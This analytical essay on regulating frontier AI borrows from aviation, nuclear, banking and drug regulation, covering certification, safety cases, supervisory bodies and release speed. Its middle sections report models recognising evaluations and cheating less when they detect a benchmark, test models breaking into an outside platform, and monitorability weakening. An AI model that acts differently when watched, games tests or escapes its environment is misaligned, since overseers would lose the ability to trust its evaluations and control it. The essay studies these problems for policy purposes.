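The target of one in a billion came from accident records. Airliners used to have a serious accident about once every million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed system failures to cause at most one catastrophe per 10 million flight hours in total. They then assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that an airliner had about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided the total equally among them, which limited each to one in a billion flight hours. Regulators also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure seems.

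These limits protect passengers only if the maker classifies each failure correctly. Boeing classified a malfunction of the 737 MAX's MCAS software in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds.

When a design has a new feature that the rules don't cover, the FAA writes "special conditions", extra requirements for that design. These must provide safety equivalent to that of the existing rules, and the public can usually comment on them. OceanGate complained that no standard existed for its carbon-fibre hull, but in aviation the lack of a standard would have been a reason for the regulator to write one.

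In 2007 the FAA wrote special conditions for the lithium-ion batteries in Boeing's 787, because its existing rules were written for older types of battery. The conditions required a design that prevented runaway overheating. In January 2013 batteries on two 787s overheated within ten days, and regulators grounded the fleet for about three months. Boeing had estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours, but the whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 by then. The requirement was right, but the evidence that the battery met it was poor.

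An AI regulator could use a similar power when a model showed an ability that existing requirements didn't cover. But the FAA can ask for "equivalent" safety only because its rules already establish how safe an aeroplane should be. Özcan, in *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, found that governments commonly define acceptable risk for nuclear energy, aviation, medicines and food, while AI companies mainly govern themselves. A government that adopted Amodei's aviation proposal would have to decide how much risk to accept before it could set meaningful special conditions.

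### How reactors got a number

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted safety goals in 1986. For people living near a plant, the risk of a quick death from a reactor accident should be at most a thousandth of their risk from all other accidents. Because this is hard to check directly, the NRC also uses a simpler target of less than one case of serious core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

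Engineers had begun estimating such frequencies with very little accident data. No large American water-cooled reactor had melted down by the early 1970s, so a government study led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, calculated the odds from the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators. The team estimated these rates partly from records in other industries. It then started with an event such as a broken pipe, traced what would follow if each safety system worked or failed, and multiplied the probabilities along each path. In 1975 it put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 for each year a reactor ran.

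A review panel concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and the NRC withdrew its support for the study's summary in January 1979. The Three Mile Island accident happened two months later. It began with a minor fault and got much worse because a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. The study had singled out small leaks and human error as important dangers. By the end of 2011, five power reactors had melted down in about 14,500 reactor-years worldwide, or roughly one per 3,000 reactor-years. Some of them were very different from the reactors Rasmussen had studied, so this rate doesn't directly refute the study's estimate. Still, the study seems to have been much better at finding weak points than at reliably estimating the total risk.

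AI developers could use the same method. For a biological attack, the branches might be whether an attacker gets past the safeguards, whether the model supplies a step the attacker couldn't otherwise manage, and whether the attacker then succeeds in a laboratory. Rasmussen's team could look up how often valves stick, but there is no similar record of how often would-be terrorists fail at laboratory work. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) warn in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that estimates for rare or new catastrophes depend on debatable assumptions and may give only a very broad range. An event tree would still be worth drawing, because it would show which safeguard a developer relies on most.

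### Three billion hours

Testing a complete system until it has proved itself is hopeless at aviation's target. Suppose failures occur at random, at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of running for T hours without one is e^(−λT). To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below λ, a tester needs a test so long that a system failing at that rate would have had only a 5 per cent chance of getting through it:

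- e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λT ≈ 3 and T ≈ 3/λ.
- For λ = 10⁻⁹, or one failure in a billion hours, T is about 3 billion hours.
- For one unit running day and night, that is some 342,000 years.

A thousand units would still need 342 years, and a single failure would make the test more than half as long again.

For hardware, engineers avoid this problem by testing the parts and combining the results. If two independent pumps each have a one in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion. A second copy of a program gives no such protection, because it contains the same mistakes.

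In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli, of NASA, examined ways around this for software that people's lives depend on. One was to have separate teams write the same program and use the answer most versions gave. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions had failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli concluded that nobody could establish such low failure rates for software.

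Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion that year with a different argument. They showed that if testers begin with no strong opinion about a program and it runs for a certain time without failing, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. Good development methods and experience with earlier programs add some evidence, but Littlewood and Strigini thought it fell far short of what a one-in-a-billion target requires.

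Aviation had already stopped trying to measure software in this way. Its standard, DO-178, which dates from the early 1980s, requires engineers to trace the code to written requirements and test it, but assigns no failure rate to a program. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) says that this documentation lets regulators audit the work, and argues that it has helped aviation to innovate by making companies less uncertain about their liability.

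*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports that no commercial airliner crash has been attributed to a failure in software certified under DO-178. Its source dates from 2011, before the 737 MAX crashes, but those arguably would not count, because MCAS did what its designers had specified. DO-178 provides good evidence that a program matches its requirements, but it can't ensure that the requirements are safe.

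Another solution is to avoid depending on complicated software. At Britain's Sizewell B reactor, which opened in 1995, engineers backed up the computerised shutdown system with a simpler one that contained no software, so the computerised system needed to be only fairly reliable.

### What billions of cheap trials can show

AI seems much easier to test than an aircraft, because a developer can run thousands of identical copies at once. If each trial costs a cent, the 3 billion failure-free trials needed to show a failure rate below one in a billion would cost $30 million, much less than training a leading model. Showing a rate below one in a million would cost $30,000.

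A failure rate per request is very different from one per flight hour, though. In mid-2025 ChatGPT's users were already sending about 2.5 billion prompts a day, so a one-in-a-billion failure would have happened two or three times a day. Most people would accept that rate for a rude joke but not for a working recipe for a pathogen. Certification for AI would therefore need classes of failure based on severity, as aviation has.

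Certification would also need a way to recognise failures. A crash is obvious, but somebody has to judge whether an answer about medicine or chemistry is dangerous, and nobody can read 3 billion answers. An automatic grader that wrongly flagged one good answer in a thousand would leave people with about 3 million to check. If the grader missed a tenth of the bad answers at random, the tester could largely make up for it by running more trials. But more trials wouldn't help if the grader couldn't detect a certain kind of bad answer at all.

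The formula also assumes that the tests resemble real use. This is roughly true for aircraft, because hazards such as storms aren't aimed at an aircraft's weaknesses. AI models, however, face attackers who search for weaknesses. If one prompt in 10 billion defeats a model's safeguards, 3 billion random trials would probably miss it, but anyone who discovers it can use it repeatedly. Small changes in wording can matter too. Levy and Perl cite research in which leading models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20 per cent of the time after such changes.

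Checking the development process instead, as DO-178 does, requires a written specification. Anthropic has a similar document, Claude's Constitution. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes its request that the model behave consistently "whether or not you think you’re being tested or observed". Testers can check whether Claude does this in a sample of cases, but no engineer can identify the parameters that make it do so or show that the other parameters don't interfere.

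The ordinary software around a model is a better candidate for certification. Engineers can specify, trace and test the code that limits which files an agent may open or which websites it may reach. As at Sizewell B, this would make safety depend less on the part that nobody can certify. It would help little when the answer itself is dangerous, as with bad medical advice.

### A statistical certificate

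Levy and Perl propose a form of certification that doesn't require anyone to understand a model's internals. A public authority would set an acceptable failure rate and define the range of inputs the certificate covers. The developer would then use two statistical tools to calculate an upper limit on the system's failure rate. The system would pass if that limit was no higher than the acceptable rate.

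A car's emergency braking system, for example, has to recognise pedestrians. The first tool, RoMA, takes a picture that the system classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies, with glare or scratches on the lens. For each copy, it records the system's confidence score for the most likely wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, perhaps after a mathematical adjustment, RoMA can estimate how often the system would choose a wrong answer. The second tool, gRoMA, averages the results over many pictures and adds a margin for sampling error.

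The public would then know what rate the authority had accepted, an independent tester could repeat the calculation, and a developer could rerun it after each update. On small aircraft collision-avoidance networks of about 300 artificial neurons, RoMA came within 1 per cent of the exact answer in under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours.

An error of up to 1 per cent, however, is far too large for a target of one in a billion. The margin for sampling error also makes such a target impractical. Levy and Perl calculate that margin with a formula called Hoeffding's inequality, under which a margin ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many samples. For a rate of one in a billion with 99 per cent confidence, the formula requires ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) samples, or about 2.3 billion billion. At a million pictures a second, that would take around 73,000 years. Counting failures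 directly would require only 4.6 billion failure-free trials. For a target of one in a thousand, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2.3 million samples, which is feasible.

The method is weaker still for language models. When researchers introduced random typing errors, the scores often did not follow a bell curve, so the formal guarantee no longer applied. The estimates were still accurate in the cases the researchers could check exactly. Levy and Perl also say that the certificate does not cover deliberate attacks or inputs outside the agreed range. The braking system is only an illustration, and they have not yet certified a real product.

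A certificate of this kind could suit a camera in a car or a filter for catching a known type of dangerous request, but it would provide very little evidence about whether a general-purpose model might one day deceive its developer.

### Models that notice the test

Every method so far assumes that a system behaves the same in tests as in use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, has found reasons to doubt this. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

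Models don't always say when they suspect they are being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites an earlier AISI result for Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time but said so in only 2.3 per cent of interactions.

Noticing a test does not necessarily change what a model does. Anthropic's investigators looked inside Mythos 5.2 for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice. According to cheema, they found such signs in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema complains that the company says little about how large the effect was, or whether it made the model look better or worse.

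*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 could complete a task by cheating. It cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line barely changed Fable 5.1's rate, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a few days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

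In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI's Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference to its score. Telling it the test's correct purpose shifted the score substantially, and telling it an incorrect purpose shifted it substantially in the opposite direction. So a test can make a model look more dangerous than it is, as well as safer.

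Fable 5.2's behaviour closely resembles that of Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software recognised emissions tests from clues such as the position of the steering wheel. Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference between test and road emissions by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. One model emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

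Volkswagen's engineers had written that software on purpose, so investigators could look for the code and prosecutors for the people responsible. A language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, but a similar remedy is available. Like the road test for cars, Hsu and Arnesen's comparison checks test results against real use, and OpenAI has begun tracking the gap between the two. A regulator could require such comparisons, with protection for users' privacy, and withdraw a certificate when the results diverged.

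Certification would work only as long as someone could see what models do in use. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind AISI's findings, found that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than expected.

### Safety cases for AI

A safety case suits AI better than aviation's numerical target does, because it can combine tests, monitoring and engineering arguments and so doesn't need a single failure rate. But it is also easier to get wrong, because a weak argument may be hard to tell from a strong one.

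OpenAI has some of the components. Before using its Astra model more widely inside the company, it introduced a compulsory alignment check and monitoring of everything the model did, including its written reasoning. It had learned earlier in the year that tests alone were not enough. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that the company's existing tests hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring before letting some staff use the model again. A safety case would go further, because the company would have to explain why passing the check made the model safe enough to use.

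Anthropic has published something much closer to a full safety case. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The section's argument consists of numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The section also lists ways the argument could fail, one of which is that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

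One claim is that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely". It rests on four arguments, each of which alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate arguments can together make a strong case if they are independent, but a model that was good at recognising tests could undermine both the company's assessment of that model and its reassuring experience with earlier ones. Similarly, versions of software written by separate teams failed together because they were less independent than they looked.

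METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of Anthropic's report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards could be relied on. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

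If a safety case rests on a model being too limited to do serious harm, it gets weaker as models improve, so it needs an early expiry date. The Royal Air Force learned a similar lesson from its Nimrod patrol aircraft. People involved in a contractor's safety case assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had been in service for 30 years, and the work missed a serious fire hazard. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

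METR's reviewers were willing to criticise, but their position was weak. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR got much more information for a second review, on the danger of AI speeding up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR could not stop Anthropic from using or selling a model in either case, whereas the NRC could refuse Oklo a licence when the company's accident analysis was too vague.

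### Nuclear warnings without nuclear rules

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has worked on nuclear systems and is now at the AI Now Institute, pointed out in a 2023 article for *Time* that leading figures in AI compared its risks to those of nuclear technology without accepting what nuclear regulation would involve. A reactor's operator has to show that the plant is safe enough before starting it, whereas AI developers were releasing models first and leaving others to find their flaws.

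Companies could reply that nuclear rules require numbers that nobody can calculate for AI, so applying them strictly would amount to a ban. They could also point out that nuclear weapons are a poor model for a commercial product. Kierans and colleagues answer the second point by comparing AI only with civil nuclear power, where the worst case is a meltdown. They argue that researchers' growing lists of AI hazards make it easier to borrow the nuclear industry's safety cases.

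The first reply is partly right, but it doesn't justify doing without nuclear-style rules. Rasmussen's numbers were poor too, and reactors still needed a licence. If a company believes its product could cause a disaster on a nuclear scale, being unable to estimate the odds is hardly a reason to supervise it less.

Khlaaf's charge is less true of some companies than it was in 2023. Anthropic has since published a long argument for the safety of its models and let outsiders criticise it, and Amodei and Altman have asked for binding rules. But a nuclear operator doesn't choose its reviewers or decide what they may see. A government could require a safety case without demanding a failure rate, provided the people judging it had full access and the power to reject it.

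## Do speed, copying and foreign competition put AI beyond other industries' rules?

Opponents of borrowed rules raise four objections, each of which is a good one against some rules. The first is that a safety case takes time to judge, while AI developers now release new models every few weeks, though companies choose much of that speed. Opponents also point out that a model can do harm before its release, but other industries have long had rules for products not yet on sale. Foreign developers may ignore domestic rules, but drug and aircraft makers compete worldwide under strict regulation. Finally, anyone can copy an open-weight model, and because nobody can undo the copying, checks before release are more important.

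### Speed

OpenAI and Anthropic released 14 flagship models in the first 265 days of 2026, according to 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article by a Chinese technology outlet. Customers move on quickly too. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reports data from the web-hosting company Vercel that put a model's half-life in use at six weeks. Regulators of drugs and aircraft are much slower, as figures from Pink Sheet's *US FDA’s Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year* and the FAA's *Airworthiness Certification* show:

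| | Time |
|---|---|
| Average gap between flagship models from OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 | 19 days |
| Median time from submission to approval for a new US drug, 2024 | 11.7 months |
| US certification of a changed version of an existing aircraft | 3–5 years |
| US certification of a new type of aircraft | 5–9 years |

A regulator can keep up with frequent releases, though, by reviewing several products at once. That is how the FDA's drug centre approved 50 new drugs in 2024, or about one a week. A regulator that spent 30 days on each of the 14 flagship models would have had one or two under review at a time. A drug-style review would be a problem because it takes nearly a year, and by then most customers would already want something newer.

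Review times depend partly on money. Before 1992 the FDA took 21 to 29 months on average to decide on a drug. Congress then let the agency charge drug companies fees, which paid for more reviewers, and the average has since fallen to about 10 months, according to Pharmacy Times (2025). In 2025 the FDA began offering some companies vouchers for a decision within one or two months. BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA's New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty* (2026) quotes a critic who says the agency's political leaders have made these decisions almost entirely themselves. One of the drugs had cut deaths by more than half in a large trial, so a fast decision was easy to defend, but the FDA's reasons for choosing some of the others are less clear.

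Aircraft certification takes years largely because the maker is still testing the aircraft. In Europe, the longest phase is when the maker shows that its design meets the requirements, according to EASA's *Aircraft certification*. An AI regulator could similarly follow a model through training and leave only a short check for the end.

Developers also choose much of their pace. In one week in September, Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all released new models. IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026) cites Ahmed Abbasi, a business professor at Notre Dame, who said developers were competing for customers' budgets and wanted to look at least as fast as their rivals. Some of the speed comes from the technology. Anthropic estimated that Claude could lead less than 1 per cent of the company's AI research work in February and 26 per cent by August. But a company that finishes a model sooner can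 still delay its release, and the heads of the leading developers said in September that they would like to slow down.

### Supervising the company instead of the product

Banks also change their products quickly, and governments mostly supervise the bank rather than approve each product. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose the same for AI. If a drug company starts to run its business badly, the pills it has already shipped don't usually become more dangerous, but a badly run bank's existing products can. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is more like banking, because a widely used model needs constant protection against new attacks.

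Rules about models must also define which models they cover. California's SB 1047 would have done this by the computing power and cost of training. In September 2024, the month the bill was vetoed, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Such models do better when given more time to process a question, and a threshold based on training does not count that extra computation. Legislators could base the threshold on dangerous abilities instead, but developers might then avoid testing for them.

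Ball and Ramakrishnan would cover any company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on developing general-purpose AI. It might work like this:

1. At regular intervals, the company reports any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in models it is training, storing or using, and how it looked for them.
2. Between reports, it discloses any decision likely to add a lot of ability or a serious risk, whether it calls the result a new model, an update or something else.
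3. It may also need a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or outside auditors for its riskiest decisions.

Regulating the company rather than each model avoids the argument about whether GPT-6.1 is a new product. It also covers dangers that no test of a single model would reveal, such as an employee sabotaging the company's security or a spy stealing a training method. Two models might be harmless separately but dangerous together, if one can act on its own and the other can provide detailed information about pathogens.

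A company might try to escape the rules by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, but banking law already deals with this by treating companies under common control as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan find it much harder to say what would happen if dangerous abilities spread to many cheaper models, and they admit they have no very good answer.

Banking also shows that supervision can fail. AIG and Lehman Brothers both had federal supervisors in 2008. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervised Lehman under a voluntary programme for investment banks. The agency's chairman closed the programme that September, saying that "voluntary regulation does not work". Supervisors of AI companies would need enough inspectors and the power to stop a company from doing something dangerous without waiting for it to report damage.

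### A FINRA for AI

The supervisor could be a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Hassabis proposed one in July. Altman and Musk praised the idea, and even David Sacks thought it had merit and preferred it to direct government regulation. Shortly after the proposal, the White House was reportedly reviewing a plan to put such a body under the SEC. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, explains that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to such bodies.

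FINRA's record is mixed. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said its fines are so low that some large firms would rather pay an occasional fine than spend what it takes to obey the rules. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", but it labeled none in the first year. A consulting firm that advises on securities lawsuits used public records to find at least 13 that it thought deserved the label.

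Independence would be harder to achieve in AI. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can risk offending one of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten frontier developers in the United States, and each would pay a large share of a similar body's budget. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare this with the credit-rating agencies before 2008, which took fees from the companies whose bonds they rated. They propose letting developers pay for shared testing equipment but not for writing the standards, and having independent institutions do the testing.

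Congress has already addressed a similar problem with auditors. In 2002, after the Enron accounting scandal, it created a board, supervised by the SEC, to inspect audit firms. Public companies fund the board through a compulsory fee, so an audit firm can't punish it by withholding money. Congress also limited how many of the board's members could be accountants. This may be a better model for AI than FINRA.

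Nguyen and colleagues raise other difficulties that FINRA has never had. A body with early access to every frontier model would be a major target for spies, and some of its findings would be military secrets. Foreign governments might not trust an American body funded by American companies. Developers currently decide what each outside tester may see, so Nguyen and colleagues want access to models, including unreleased ones, written into the same agreements as the funding.

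They also want the body to certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring rather than a single version of a model. That would make the body more like FINRA, which inspects firms, than Hassabis's plan for 30-day tests would. Tests before release would still be useful for a few severe dangers. Yoshua Bengio's objection is probably the most important. He wants a clear timetable for making the rules compulsory, and independent audits of whether companies follow them. Without these, companies could leave as soon as the body found a problem that was expensive to fix.

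### Copying

That nobody can recall a published model is a fact about digital files, though publishing it is still the developer's choice.

Biology has the same problem with dangerous information, which nobody can withdraw once it is published. In 2005 scientists reconstructed the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic and wanted to publish its genetic sequence. A US government advisory board reviewed the papers first and supported publication because it thought the benefits for research outweighed the danger. However, making a virus from its sequence takes a laboratory and skill, while running a downloaded model takes only computers.

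A published software flaw can't be taken back either, but people can repair the affected software, which makes the flaw useless to attackers. But attackers were still finding unrepaired systems years after a flaw in a program called Log4j became public in 2021. An open-weight model that is good at hacking is worse in that it can keep finding new flaws. Its developer could still follow the software industry's practice of warning defenders first, by giving them the model some weeks before everyone else.

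Open-weight models are close enough to the frontier for this to matter. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and another open model could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had driven Anthropic's business growth. In late 2026, the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones.

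Developers can try to leave dangerous knowledge out of a model's training. This will probably do little to prevent hacking, which uses the same programming skills that customers pay for. It may work better for biological weapons, which depend more on specialised facts, but someone with the missing material could try to train the model on it later.

For a dangerous open-weight model, a regulator needs a check before release, better defences for hospitals and power grids, or both. It has little reason to burden the many open models that are far from dangerous. The European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork unless they are among the most advanced.

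### Harm before release

A law that applies when a company sells a product doesn't cover models that the company uses only internally. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites a METR estimate that developers' internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. Developers use their internal models to help build the next generation, so a hidden fault could spread to later models before any customer saw it.

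This problem is common in other industries. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, looked at how American law treats three kinds of dangerous product before sale:

- A laboratory must register with the government before it may possess certain pathogens and toxins. It needs plans for security, safe handling and accidents, and the Attorney General checks the people involved.
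- A company researching a new chemical in small quantities must assess the risk to health and warn everyone who might come into contact with it. To try the chemical on a test market, it must also persuade the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that this poses no unreasonable risk, and state how much it will make and how many people may be exposed.
- The maker of a new pesticide generally needs an EPA permit for field tests, and has to submit what it already knows about the pesticide's effects on people, animals and plants.

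These rules are stricter when more people could be harmed, and a law on AI could work the same way. A few researchers studying a model on isolated computers might only need to keep records. A company that wanted thousands of copies of a model to write its software would have to test the model first and limit what the copies could access. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies adopt similar measures themselves, with an internal team to run the tests and a separate board to decide whether staff may use the model.

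In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic and Google have reported similar incidents. The European Commission wants to know whether the companies broke the AI Act. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information, including whether they run models in environments the models can't escape from (Constantin, 2026, *AI must remain under human direction*). Formal investigations could open in December or January and could lead to fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission is still studying the companies' answers.

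The companies may be able to rely on Article 2(8) of the Act, which exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or into service. Some lawyers say this covers both companies' incidents, which happened during tests. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, describes the Act as product legislation, which makes its reach over unreleased models uncertain. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase seems to mean a planned trial rather than a laboratory test that goes wrong.

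The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that developers of the most advanced models must manage serious risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Pistillo offers some support for this view, suggesting that a company that builds a model into its own internal systems has arguably put it into service, so the exemption for earlier testing no longer applies. A separate exemption, in Article 2(6), covers only models made solely for scientific research.

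Pistillo uses EU chemicals law to explain what counts as scientific research. That law defines it as work done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and treats product development separately. An AI company that trains a deliberately deceptive model to study deception would probably qualify, but one that uses a model to improve its next product probably would not. It is unclear whether a court would borrow these definitions, and a model that has escaped its test environment is not under controlled conditions.

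The Commission's reading better fits the Act's purpose, though the wording may support the companies. Legislators could settle the dispute by rewriting the exemption. California's 2025 law already requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally.

### Foreign competition

Chinese AI developers are also regulated, contrary to the assumption behind the claim that regulation would hand China the lead. Since August 2023, companies offering chatbots to the Chinese public have generally had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, still produced a model in July 2026 that almost equalled the best American ones. But China's rules are mostly about political content and do not cover models that a company keeps to itself. The Chinese case therefore shows that a developer can register its products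 and stay competitive, but it provides little evidence about the burden of testing for catastrophic dangers.

Some people suspect that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on the outputs of American models. If it did, slowing American releases would slow some Chinese progress too.

Aviation and medicine give more reason to doubt the claim. Boeing and Airbus compete worldwide, and each needs approval from both European and American regulators. These regulators check each other's certificates, so neither company can gain an advantage by basing itself where the rules are weaker. Many countries rely on the FDA's decisions about drugs, which makes its approval valuable abroad. American drug companies have done well under strict rules, though high American prices have also helped.

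AI rules can also bind foreign companies that want domestic customers. The EU's law already applies to American developers that sell in the EU, and The Next Web quotes a lawyer who says being based in the US does not put them beyond the regulator's reach. Enforcing the law may provoke US retaliation, since President Trump threatened the EU with tariffs after it fined Google in July under another law.

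The argument is stronger when it is about security instead of sales. A foreign army can use a model that has no permission to be sold in the United States, and criminals can download an open one. American rules would not remove these dangers, and rules that slowed American developers could weaken their ability to defend against them. The size of this effect depends on the rule. A 30-day review before release lets a company keep training its next model, so it should reduce a technical lead only slightly. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before using a new model for further development could use up much of a lead of a few months, unless other countries agreed to wait too. A requirement to report serious accidents would barely slow developers down.

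Officials made a similar argument in 1998, when they feared that swaps business would move to London. Some of it might have moved, but keeping the business at home did not protect American taxpayers from AIG's losses.

### Small firms

Sacks is right that audits have fixed costs. If a yearly audit cost $5 million, a company that spent $1 billion on AI would barely notice, but a start-up with a budget of $10 million would lose half of it. Euronews (2026) reports a related complaint from European companies, who say the AI Act makes them spend money on lawyers that could have gone to engineers.

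Legislators can exempt most small firms by setting a threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan's limit of $1 billion a year would exempt the business Sacks described, which trains dozens of small models for its own use. The EU's extra duties on catastrophic risks apply only to developers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. A start-up large enough to compete with OpenAI would have to pay for audits, but it could probably afford them.

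A spending threshold also exempts a small company with a dangerous model, and this will matter more as training gets cheaper. One solution is a narrower rule requiring anyone who publishes the weights of a highly capable model, whatever their size, to test it for a few severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons. The government could run these tests for free for small developers. The FDA similarly waives the application fee for a small company's first drug, but still requires the company to show that the drug is safe.
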